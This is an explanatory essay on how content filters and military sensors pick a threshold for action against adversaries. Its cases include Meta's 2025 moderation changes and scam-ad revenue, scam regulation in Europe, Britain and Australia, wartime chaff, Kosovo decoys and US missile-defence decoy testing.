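On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that its automatic filters, which had looked for every kind of violation, would concentrate on illegal and severe ones, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Meta would generally wait for a user's report before acting on the rest. It would also require much higher confidence before the filters removed anything. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces the video announcement, in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called this a trade-off and said "we're going to catch less bad stuff" in return for removing fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

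His main reason was that a platform of Meta's size affects millions of people if it wrongly removes just 1% of posts. He also argued that governments and the press had pushed for too much censorship, and described the recent American elections as a cultural turning point. His colleague Joel Kaplan told Fox News that the incoming Trump administration made a difference too. False alarms now did Meta more harm, at least politically, and under the blocking rule that is enough to justify a higher threshold, even though its classifiers had not suddenly got worse or its opponents better.

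Meta soon reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of most kinds of harmful content had stayed about the same. Prevalence is the share of all views that go to content that breaks Meta's rules, which Meta estimates from samples. The exceptions included violent content and bullying, which both increased on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

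Meta could have halved its mistakes without improving its classifiers at all. The number of wrong removals depends on how many posts the company removes and on its precision, the share of removals that are correct:

wrong removals = removals × (1 − precision)

If a platform halves its removals, its mistaken removals also halve, even if precision stays the same. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down 54% from a year earlier. Its actions against bullying and harassment fell 35%, from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. These figures are worldwide, while the halving of mistakes was in the United States, so they can't be combined exactly, but the fall in removals could explain most of the improvement. The digital rights group SMEX similarly objected that the numbers look better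 partly because Meta is looking for fewer violations.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in 12 is wrong. Meta has also said that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calculates that share from hundreds of billions of posts and comments, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

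The best sign of better discrimination is the fall in nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, which Meta credits to large language models. Overall precision was about 90% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Social Media Today, so the fall did not come with lower precision. But Meta does not give precision for nudity alone, and it could have accepted more mistakes there. Violent content became more common over the same months, which Meta attributes to world events.

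### Did abuse increase?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that the policy could end enforcement in 97% of key areas. It based that estimate on the announcement. In June 2026 the group published a study of what had happened, using nearly 8 million Facebook comments addressed to 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party.

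The table's totals for all abuse come from ASIS International (2026), and the other counts come from Ynetnews. Each percentage is a count divided by the number of comments in that period, 2.2 million before the change and 5.6 million after it.

| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
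| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The group's headline finding was that abuse of politicians had tripled. Comments of every kind had more than doubled, partly because Meta had begun recommending political posts again, so the shares of comments that were abusive are better evidence about the filters than the counts. Bullying made up the same share of comments as before, while the shares for threats and hate rose by about two thirds.

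Even the rise in threats may not be due to the filters. The second period covers the first months of a new presidency, when people may have been angrier whatever Meta did, and the study had no other platform for comparison. It also sorted the comments with language models that were about 79% accurate. The filters may still have contributed, since Meta's automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods, while removals prompted by user reports rose only from about 3 million to 3.5 million. Meta questioned the study's conclusions and said its own data showed hate speech holding steady throughout 2025.

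Civil liberties groups were more divided. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, was encouraged that Meta had admitted its automated systems make mistakes. Those mistakes had included removing posts by gay and transgender users, which EFF (2025) called heavy censorship. The group later objected that Meta was loosening its rules selectively, in ways that mostly allowed more hostility towards the same people.

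### When the opponent pays

Unlike a person who posts a threat, a scam advertiser pays Meta each time the ad is shown. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (November 2025) described internal documents that Meta staff had written since 2021. In late 2024, staff projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods, such as illegal casinos and prohibited medical products, would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion.

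Meta's staff also estimated that the company showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. These earned about $7 billion a year, or roughly $1.30 per thousand showings. Another internal presentation estimated that Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

Meta's own systems flagged many of the advertisers as suspicious, but Meta banned an advertiser only if the systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Staff could flag a small advertiser eight times for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes.

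Meta's rules failed to cover some scams. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, and its staff found that only 23% broke the rules. The rest, which included fake concert tickets and designer goods at 80% off, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Even an accurate classifier trained to enforce those rules would treat most of the Singapore scams as legitimate advertising.

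Meta often failed to use users' reports of scams, which should have been a free source of labels. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. In one later case, criminals took over the account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. By the time it acted, one former colleague had lost C$40,000 and at least four others had been defrauded. This was not a paid advertisement, but the reports could have alerted Meta promptly to what it had missed, as spam reports had done for email providers.

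### What a 95% threshold implies

Under the blocking rule, a company that only wanted to minimise its own costs would choose a 95% threshold if banning an honest advertiser cost it 19 times as much as missing a scam advertiser. This ratio is an inference from the threshold, and Reuters did not report that anyone at Meta had made such a calculation.

The inference assumes that Meta's probabilities are accurate. If only 80% of the advertisers scored at 95% were fraudsters, the threshold would imply that a miss is a quarter as bad as a false alarm. The inference also assumes that Meta considered only its own costs and had to choose between banning an advertiser and doing nothing, and either assumption could be wrong. A small shop may get most of its customers through Facebook, and a wrongful ban could close it. A high threshold might therefore reflect concern for honest advertisers, though that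 concern is a weaker justification for allowing 500 strikes.

An invented example shows how a scammer's spending on advertisements can raise the threshold for a ban. Suppose that wrongly banning an honest advertiser costs Meta $1,900 in future revenue. A scammer spends $500 on advertisements and takes $10,000 from victims, and legal costs and departing users cost Meta 6% of that, or $600. Failing to ban the scammer then costs Meta $600 − $500 = $100, so Meta does best financially if it bans only advertisers that are at least 95% likely to be scammers, because 1,900 / (1,900 + 100) = 95%. If the scammer's $500 did not count, the threshold would be 1,900 / (1,900 + 600), or 76%.

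The $500 in this example is more than Meta would lose by removing a real scammer. Advertisers compete for each space in an auction, so when one leaves, the next-highest bidder takes the space for slightly less. For the same reason, Meta would lose less than $16 billion if every prohibited advertisement disappeared at once. However, scammers' bids also raise the prices honest advertisers pay, and Meta would lose some of that extra revenue.

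### Charging suspects more

In 2024 Meta began charging suspected fraudsters below the 95% threshold more for ads, rather than banning them or doing nothing. It called these higher prices "penalty bids".

If Meta counts a suspect's bid at half its value, a scammer who bids $15 per thousand showings loses to an honest advertiser who bids $10, because the $15 counts as $7.50. A scammer who bids $24 still wins and pays at least $20. The penalty therefore removes the less profitable scams and leaves those whose victims lose enough to cover the higher price. Meta also earns more from each scam that remains, so failing to catch one costs it less and the case for a ban is weaker. Honest advertisers who are wrongly suspected either lose auctions or pay extra, so Meta earns money from some of its false alarms.

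Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said that in tests over the following months, scam reports fell and total advertising revenue fell slightly. Those results count against the idea that the penalty was just a way to make more money from scammers.

The limit on lost revenue is harder to explain. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta earned around $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk. If the team had made no mistakes and used its whole allowance on those advertisements, it could have cut that revenue by less than 4%. The allowance also covered honest advertisements blocked by mistake, so a better classifier would have let the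 team remove somewhat more fraud, but even a perfect one would soon have reached the limit. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

### Where Meta concentrated its efforts

Meta reduced fraud where missing it could harm the company. In 2022 it classified scam advertisements in general as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and well-known brands, because their scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. In October 2024 executives presented Zuckerberg with a plan to focus on countries where they expected regulators to act soon. Meta then aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams and other prohibited advertising from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

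The executives had also compared fraud revenue with the likely penalties, and expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to a document from November 2024, the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the riskiest scam advertisements almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement, and the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

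Competition did not seem to help. An internal review in April 2025 concluded that scammers found it easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Users have no obvious way to compare the two, and victims of scam advertisements may never blame the platform.

Stone said the documents gave a "selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had later found the true figure to be lower, but declined to give it. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far in 2025.

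A 58% fall in reports could well mean that there were fewer scams, though users may also stop reporting scams if they expect Meta to ignore the reports. The 134 million removals are weaker evidence, because removals rise when a company gets better at finding scams or when it attracts more of them. They also can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, which counts every time an advertisement is shown. Meta's corrected estimate of its scam revenue is missing, so outsiders can't tell how far wrong the 10.1% was.

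Meta's social networks are blocked in China, but companies there buy advertisements on them aimed at people abroad. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta earned about $18 billion in China in 2024, including some $3 billion from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other prohibited advertising (summarised in Fortune, 2025). Meta's staff attributed a quarter of all such advertisements worldwide to China.

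### Lawsuits and fines

By December 2026 Meta faced legal action in several places. In October, Rhode Island became the first American state to sue the company over scam advertisements, after a similar suit by Santa Clara County in California. The state accuses Meta of deceiving the public about its efforts to prevent fraud while helping scammers design their advertisements and find likely victims (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). In September, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta sued over crypto fraud* that three people who say they lost money to cryptocurrency scams had made similar claims in a class action.

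These suits stress Meta's help because Section 230, a 1996 American law, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post but is less likely to protect a company that helped create the material. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) describes how the Consumer Federation of America is contesting Meta's claim to this immunity in another case.

Meta has also argued that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). This is reasonable, since no classifier catches everything, but it does little to answer the complaint that Meta kept advertisers its systems had already flagged. If the plaintiffs win damages that depend on victims' losses, Meta will bear a larger share of those losses, but none of these cases has produced such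 an award.

European regulators have more power to fine Meta. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess the risk of scam advertisements properly or act effectively against them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said Meta had not done enough to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, often automatically, or to let users report them. It wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities and exchange warnings with banks.

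Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. It told the Associated Press that in the last year it had taken down 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The findings are preliminary and Meta can still contest them, but if the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue, which was more than $200 billion in 2025. A $12 billion fine would be far above the $1 billion Meta's staff had expected, and more than the company was earning in a year from higher-risk scams. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and because a fine for poor procedures does not rise with each victim, it may persuade a company to improve its paperwork more than its classifier.

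Britain is also relying on fines. In July 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, proposed a code on fraudulent advertising under the Online Safety Act, and the government backed it on December 1. Anadolu's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams* (2026) reports that platforms would have to make it harder for scammers to open advertising accounts, keep banned advertisers from coming back, and apply stricter checks to advertisers of financial services. They would also have to test their AI tools for weaknesses that criminals could exploit. Anadolu gives the maximum fine as $24 million, but the Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue if that is higher, as it would be for Meta.

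None of this would make platforms contribute to the refunds that British banks now pay. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, so the banks are covering a lot of fraud that starts on Meta's platforms.

### Making platforms pay victims' banks

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, a law passed in February 2025, allows victims to seek compensation from banks, phone companies or digital platforms that fail in their duties to prevent scams. The duties apply to an industry only once the government has designated it.

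Under European Union payment rules that negotiators agreed in November 2025, a platform must repay a bank that has refunded a fraud victim if the platform failed to remove the fraudulent content after someone reported it (European Parliament's *Payment services deal*). Companies that advertise financial services on the largest platforms and search engines will also have to show that they are legally allowed to offer them. Like the new checks on email senders, this requirement reduces reliance on the classifier, although criminals can still hijack an approved advertiser's account.

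A parliamentary committee approved the rules on December 1, 2026, and the full parliament was due to vote on December 14. The rules apply 21 months after they enter into force, so platforms will not have to comply until the autumn of 2028 at the earliest.

Even then, the amounts may be small. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) explains that the new right to a refund for impersonation applies only when the criminal poses as the victim's own bank. A customer who sees a false celebrity endorsement on Facebook and sends money to a fake investment firm would not qualify. Banks must also cover losses when their own fraud prevention falls short, but otherwise they may have nothing to reclaim from the platform. Greens/EFA, the Green group in the European Parliament, complained in *Win for consumers with new bank liability* that national governments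 had blocked a proposal to make platforms liable for most of the scams on social media.

Suppose that scam advertisements on a platform cost Europeans €100 million, that banks refund 20% of this, and that the platform had ignored a warning in a tenth of the refunded cases. The platform would owe €2 million, or 2% of the losses. It could avoid owing anything by acting promptly on every warning, which would be a real improvement on ignoring 96% of valid reports. But it would owe nothing for a scam that nobody had reported, so the rule gives it little reason to build a classifier that finds scams before anyone reports them.

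## Military decoys

An air defence force that lets a bomber or missile through loses people and cities on its own side, so its borne share is close to 1. The blocking rule therefore implies that armed forces should care far more about telling real weapons from decoys than Meta cares about telling scams from honest advertisements. But most armed forces spend most of their time at peace, when no enemy is trying to fool them, so they have to judge their systems by tests they set themselves. In commerce, firms that bear the loss from a miss often also face their opponents every day, so military history helps to separate the effects of these two conditions.

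For a military classifier, a miss is a real weapon or vehicle that the operator leaves alone, and a false alarm is a decoy that the operator shoots at.

### Foil over Hamburg

In the Second World War, German radar found British bombers by the radio waves they reflected. Strips of metal foil also reflect radio waves, especially if they are about half as long as the wavelength. The Würzburg radars that aimed German anti-aircraft guns used a wavelength of 53.6 cm, according to *Düppel considerations*, a chronology of the German response, so strips about 27 cm long worked well against them. *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)* notes that these radars had been concentrated in a band 10 megahertz wide, only about 2% of their frequency, so one length of strip worked against nearly all of them.

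The British called the strips Window, and the modern name is chaff. Both the British and the Germans thought of the idea well before anyone used it. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, each side held it back for fear that the other would copy it. A spammer has to use a new trick to earn anything from it, but an air force can save one for years. A quiet period is therefore weak evidence of how well a military defence would cope.

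Bombers first dropped Window on the night of July 24–25, 1943, on their way to Hamburg. A radar station on the island of Heligoland picked up the equivalent of 11,000 bombers, according to the History Learning Site. Its operators knew this was impossible but could hardly find the real aircraft among the false ones. The British lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5% (RallyPoint's *Operation Gomorrah Is Launched*). A newspaper account in Heinl Radio News Service's *Heinl radio business letter (July-Dec 1945)* called these the lowest losses of any heavy attack on Germany.

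The Heligoland station also reported that the false aircraft were stationary or slow, which suggested a way to recognise them. Foil soon slows to the speed of the wind, while a bomber maintains its speed. Because of the Doppler effect, an object moving towards a radar at speed v raises the frequency of its echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. For a Würzburg radar, the increase is about 373 hertz for a bomber approaching at 100 metres per second and about 37 hertz for foil drifting towards the radar at 10 metres per second.

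A German modification called Würzlaus kept the radar's pulses in step so that operators could detect this difference. Another, Nürnberg, let them listen for the flutter that propellers add to an echo. Both improved discrimination by giving operators new information, but neither was perfect. A bomber flying across the beam gets no closer to the radar, so its echo hardly changes frequency. A strong wind also makes foil look faster.

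*Düppel considerations* reports that a section of the German air ministry called for immediate action against foil in October 1942, and that a test station suggested the Doppler method in January 1943. The Germans demonstrated a version of Würzlaus on August 10, seventeen days after the first Hamburg raid. They had known about the problem for nine months before the raid and had a likely solution for six, so they learned little about radar from it, but it made the work urgent.

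### Flares and heat-seeking missiles

A heat-seeking missile steers by the infrared light from an aircraft's engine. Early versions followed the strongest source, so a pilot could escape by dropping a flare brighter than the engine.

Designers responded with two-colour seekers, which compare a source's brightness in two wavelength bands. Flares burn much hotter than the visible parts of an engine, and hotter objects give off a larger share of their light at short wavelengths. Suppose the engine parts are at 900 kelvin (about 630°C) and the flare is at 2,000 kelvin. If both radiate like ideal hot bodies, the engine is about 0.6 times as bright at 2 micrometres as at 4, and the flare is about 4.5 times as bright. A bigger flare is brighter at both wavelengths by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same and the seeker can still distinguish the flare from the engine.

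Flare makers then changed their chemical mixtures to imitate an engine's ratio more closely. Newer seekers, such as the one on the American AIM-9X Sidewinder, form an image, so they can also use shape and movement. An aircraft has wings and keeps its speed, while a flare is a small blob that slows down and falls. With each new seeker, a decoy had to copy another property of the aircraft, which made good decoys harder to build. Some aircraft now carry lasers that dazzle the seeker, which removes the need to imitate the aircraft.

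### Counting tanks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Serbian forces for 78 days to drive them out of Kosovo. Its pilots faced those forces daily, but they usually flew above 10,000 feet to avoid ground fire and had no troops below to check what they had hit. The Serbs hid their tanks and built fake ones from logs and old lorry wheels. They also protected a bridge by building a copy from plastic sheeting 300 metres away, and NATO "destroyed" the copy many times, according to The Independent.

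Estimates of what NATO hit differed enormously. The table's figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000).

| Estimate | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serbian claims | 13 | 6 | 27 |

Much of the gap arises because Newsweek and NATO counted different things. A NATO team searched Kosovo in July 1999 and found the wrecks of 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. Newsweek counted the 14 tanks, while NATO counted all 26 vehicles and added 67 that it considered hit based on other evidence, such as cockpit video and aerial photographs, for a total of 93. Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, confirms that this total included self-propelled guns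 and covered both damaged and destroyed vehicles.

Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is published by supporters of the Air Force, argues that the Serbs had up to three months to tow damaged vehicles away before the team arrived. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, offers some support for this. Haun flew 28 missions over Kosovo and returned in 2010 to six of the places he had attacked. Witnesses confirmed the strikes in which he had seen the target clearly, and described how the Serbs or NATO troops had removed damaged vehicles. They did not confirm his strike on a barn, where he had only inferred from mud tracks and earthworks that there were tanks inside. Haun calls his evidence anecdotal, and unexploded bombs kept him away from areas where the Serbs had put many of their decoys.

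Other evidence suggests that even 93 was too high. Fisk (1999), in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, reported that NATO officers counted 250 undamaged tanks leaving in just the first stage of the Serbian withdrawal. If the Serbs had about 300 tanks in Kosovo, as American commanders said, no more than about 50 can have been missing or damaged. Some of the 93 were guns, and officers beside a road may have overlooked damage, but this doesn't explain the whole difference between the two figures.

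The number of decoys hit is just as uncertain. NATO investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. It accepted 93 and classed 19 as duplicate reports, 60 as unconfirmed and nine as strikes on decoys, The Independent reported. If NATO classed the other reports correctly, decoys drew between 5% and 38% of the 181 reported strikes, depending on how many of the 60 unconfirmed strikes hit decoys.

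NATO's pilots faced an opponent daily without getting reliable labels, much as a bank does when cardholders take weeks to dispute payments. The Serbs could see what worked and adapted fast. Haun writes that the same tactics rarely succeeded for more than a few days. Serbian troops began driving civilian cars, which NATO's rules forbade pilots to attack, using them as cover the way spammers use harmless words.

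American forces later improved, with more drones that sent back live video and better cameras on attack aircraft. Over Afghanistan in 2004, Haun could often tell a man from a woman by their walk. He also warns against judging the Kosovo campaign by the number of tanks it hit, since a serious threat from the air makes an enemy hide its tanks, leaving fewer to hit. But he doesn't claim that the strikes worked, because Serbian troops went on driving people from their homes without the tanks.

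### Warheads among balloons

No enemy has ever tested the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, the United States' defence against intercontinental missiles. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to stop a small attack from North Korea. Each carries a kill vehicle, a small spacecraft that destroys a warhead by crashing into it above the atmosphere.

A warhead from North Korea would spend 20 to 30 minutes in space, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Space has no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so a decoy balloon follows the same path as a nuclear warhead. The atmosphere separates the balloons from the warhead only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

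*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), a study by 11 physicists and engineers for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes several ways an attacker can use balloons as decoys. The attacker can make them look like the warhead, or make every object look different so the defender doesn't know what to look for. It can also put the warhead inside a balloon and release it with many empty ones. This last method, called anti-simulation, disguises the warhead as a decoy. The attacker only has to make the balloons hard to tell apart, without copying the warhead's appearance. A warhead may change the temperature of the balloon around it, but the attacker can also vary the balloons' temperatures with different surface coatings.

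The kill vehicle can't rely on shape either. Wright explains in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) that each object looks like a point of light until one or two seconds before impact. In one second, even an advanced kill vehicle could shift its path by only about 20 metres, and the objects may be hundreds of metres apart.

### How many objects to shoot at

Suppose a missile releases one warhead and ten decoys. If the defender's sensor accepts 95% of warheads and 20% of decoys as real, the average number of objects to shoot at is:

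0.95 + 10 × 0.20 = 2.95

The American Physical Society expects the defender to fire four or five interceptors at each object it can't rule out as a warhead. The table assumes four. Its last column gives the chance that the sensor misclassifies at least one warhead as a decoy in an attack by ten such missiles.

| Sensor accepts | Objects to shoot at per missile | Interceptors per missile | Chance of ignoring a warhead, ten missiles |
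|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of warheads, 20% of decoys | 2.95 | 12 | 40% |
| 99% of warheads, 50% of decoys | 5.99 | 24 | 10% |
| 95% of warheads, 95% of decoys | 10.45 | 42 | 40% |

In the first row, 44 interceptors are enough for three missiles. In the second row, the defender lowers its threshold, so it might ignore fewer warheads but run out of interceptors after one missile. In the third row, the sensor can't tell warheads from decoys at all, and a single missile uses up almost the whole stock.

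A version of the blocking rule explains why the defender can't just be more selective. The defender uses up an interceptor whether the target is a warhead or a decoy, so firing is worthwhile when pD > c, where p is the probability that the object is a warhead, D is the damage a warhead would do and c is the cost of firing. Current interceptors cost about $70 million each, so firing four at an object costs $280 million. If a nuclear explosion in a city cost $1 trillion, the defender should fire at any object with more than a 0.028% chance of being a warhead. If one of 11 identical balloons holds a warhead, each has a 9% chance of being the one. The defender should therefore shoot at all of them, and is limited by the number of interceptors it owns.

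An attacker can add another decoy balloon very cheaply. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the American government, concluded in a 2010 study that an attacker could in principle field countermeasures that the defence could not handle at a reasonable extra cost. *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)* (Aftergood, 2016) describes the summary that the government later released.

### Could North Korea build good decoys?

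Sessler and colleagues argued that any country able to build a long-range missile could also build countermeasures that would defeat the planned American missile defense system. They objected that the Pentagon would judge the system's readiness only against a threat with no credible countermeasures.

The Pentagon replied, as Boese of the Arms Control Association reported in 2003, that likely enemies would probably be unable to make effective decoys soon. It also planned other weapons to hit missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, before they could release decoys. But an American Physical Society study that July found boost-phase defence virtually impossible in all but a few circumstances (Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003)).

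The first half is more plausible, because decoys have to work as well as exist. In American tests, one decoy balloon failed to inflate properly in 2000 and others failed to deploy in 2008. But American intelligence agencies predicted in 1999 that new missile powers would have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested intercontinental missiles. The American Physical Society says North Korea has shown it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, which could surround a warhead with debris that looks similar on radar. North Korea could also test warhead-hiding balloons on the ground, where nobody would see them. No public evidence shows which decoys it has, though.

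The case about decoys doesn't depend on the American Physical Society's report criticising the system. A 2012 National Academies review that Congress had ordered called discrimination the most formidable challenge for this kind of missile defence. The society's panel included several known supporters of arms control, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats* (2022). The society also admitted errors in the report's 2022 edition, which had understated how well a novel plan for shooting down missiles might work (Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022)).

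### Tests with known answers

In 1997 and 1998 the Pentagon flew kill vehicles past a mock warhead and a set of decoys, only to observe them. The kill vehicles could not tell some of the decoys from the warhead. Wright found that later tests replaced those decoys with ones that were easy to distinguish.

| Tests | Decoys | Appearance to the kill vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | Various | Some looked the same as the warhead |
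| 1999–2000 | One 2.2-metre balloon | About six times as bright as the warhead |
| 2001 | One 1.7-metre balloon | Probably over three times as bright |
| 2002 | The same, plus two 0.6-metre balloons | Large one about three times as bright, small ones a third to a half as bright |
| 2006–2007 | None | – |
| 2014 | Apparently two | Agency rated the task near the minimum difficulty |
| 2017 | Apparently one | Much dimmer |

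The testers also programmed the kill vehicle in advance with what each object would look like, information that a real attacker would be very unlikely to give the defender. During a test in July 2000, Ronald Kadish, who ran the programme, heard that the balloon had not inflated properly. He said on camera that the decoy would not "look exactly like what we expected" and that this was a problem for the system. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so the test did not show how serious the problem was.

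Through 2018 the testers had also never used a tumbling warhead, whose brightness flickers as it turns, although they had planned several such tests for 2001 and 2002. A North Korean warhead might well tumble, whether or not its makers intended it to.

Even under these conditions, the interceptors destroyed their targets in only 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and the American Physical Society's 2025 report. Many of the failures had nothing to do with decoys. When a kill vehicle fails to separate from its rocket, for example, the test provides no evidence about discrimination, so the programme has learned less about decoys than the number of tests suggests.

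The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the system, disputes the critics' conclusion. Its spokesman Robert Carver told Breaking Defense in 2022 that the system had destroyed intercontinental-range targets in two realistic tests since 2017, and that the interceptors had picked out the warheads even though both targets used countermeasures. The Pentagon's independent test office agreed that the system could stop a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures". Agency officials add that safety rules limit how realistic a test can be, and that outside scientists rely on old data because they can't see classified information.

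Carver and the critics may both be right, because a balloon much dimmer than the warhead counts as a countermeasure, but the dispute is about decoys that resemble the warhead. Secrecy doesn't fully answer that criticism, since the Pentagon's test office can see classified results and still judged in 2021 that the agency's simulations lagged behind realistic threats, including countermeasures. A scripted test, like a static benchmark for AI agents, shows only how a system handles tricks its makers already know.

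### A contractor with one customer

Companies that sell email filters lose customers when spam gets through. A missile defence contractor has one customer, and no enemy has ever fired an intercontinental missile at that customer. The contractor's income depends on meeting the specifications and passing the tests, so it has little financial reason to prepare for decoys that the specifications and tests leave out.

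A military contractor can have much less to gain than its country from fixing a weak sensor. Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, so there is about a 1% chance that an enemy will expose the weakness within ten years. Fixing the sensor would cost $1 billion. A failure would cost the country $1 trillion and the contractor $10 billion in lost business. On average, the fix is worth $10 billion to the country but only $100 million to the contractor, so the contractor won't make it unless the government pays.

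The government could pay for the fix and set harder tests to check it. But each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and a failure is embarrassing. The Missile Defense Agency also says that testing sends adversaries a "credible message" about American defences. This aim is reasonable because an enemy that believes in the defence may never attack, and it could learn from a public failure which decoys to build. But it also gives the government, like the seller, a reason to prefer tests that succeed, whereas the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market wanted to know which cars were bad.

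To meet a presidential deadline of 2004, the government exempted the system from the usual "fly before you buy" rule. It installed most of the interceptors before any of the same design had hit a target in a test.

Governments act on failures they can see. In 2019 the Pentagon cancelled a redesigned kill vehicle after it ran into serious technical problems and its cost tripled. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Lockheed Martin's replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, fell 18 months behind because of trouble with its motor. A bad motor can be found on a test stand, but a sensor's inability to recognise a disguised warhead will show up only in a test that flies one.

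The new interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, which lets it hit more objects but doesn't help it distinguish warheads from decoys. The Pentagon estimates that 31 interceptors, including ten for testing, will cost $18 billion over the program's lifetime, or almost $600 million each.

A Pentagon radar in Alaska, built by Lockheed Martin to tell warheads from decoys, tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile for the first time on June 23, 2025 (Hair (2025), *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*). The Missile Defense Agency had originally planned the test for fiscal 2022 (Breaking Defense, *Missile Defense Agency’s long-range radar tracks ICBM test target for first time* (2025)). Lockheed Martin said in *An American Shield* (2025) that the radar had also distinguished targets from other objects, but this matters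 only if those objects resembled a warhead. In 2026 the first large tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, focused on software and on the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026)).

JASON suggested that the agency give outside laboratories and academics full access to the programme and let them stand in for a real enemy, as a "red team" that looks for ways to defeat the system. A red team would have less reason than the contractor or the agency to choose an easy decoy. The American Physical Society's *Missile Defense Systems* (2022) similarly called for testing under real-world conditions and regular independent reviews.

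Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, has faced real opponents for more than a decade and has improved greatly in that time. It now reportedly stops 80% to 90% of the rockets it engages. Frequent attacks probably helped, but its job is also easier than intercepting missiles in space, because its targets fly through air that would slow light decoys.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

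Ukraine and Russia have both used decoys on a large scale. In 2022 Ukraine set out wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers, and Russia fired cruise missiles at some of them. A cruise missile costs far more than a wooden copy, so Ukraine gained each time Russia wasted a missile on one.

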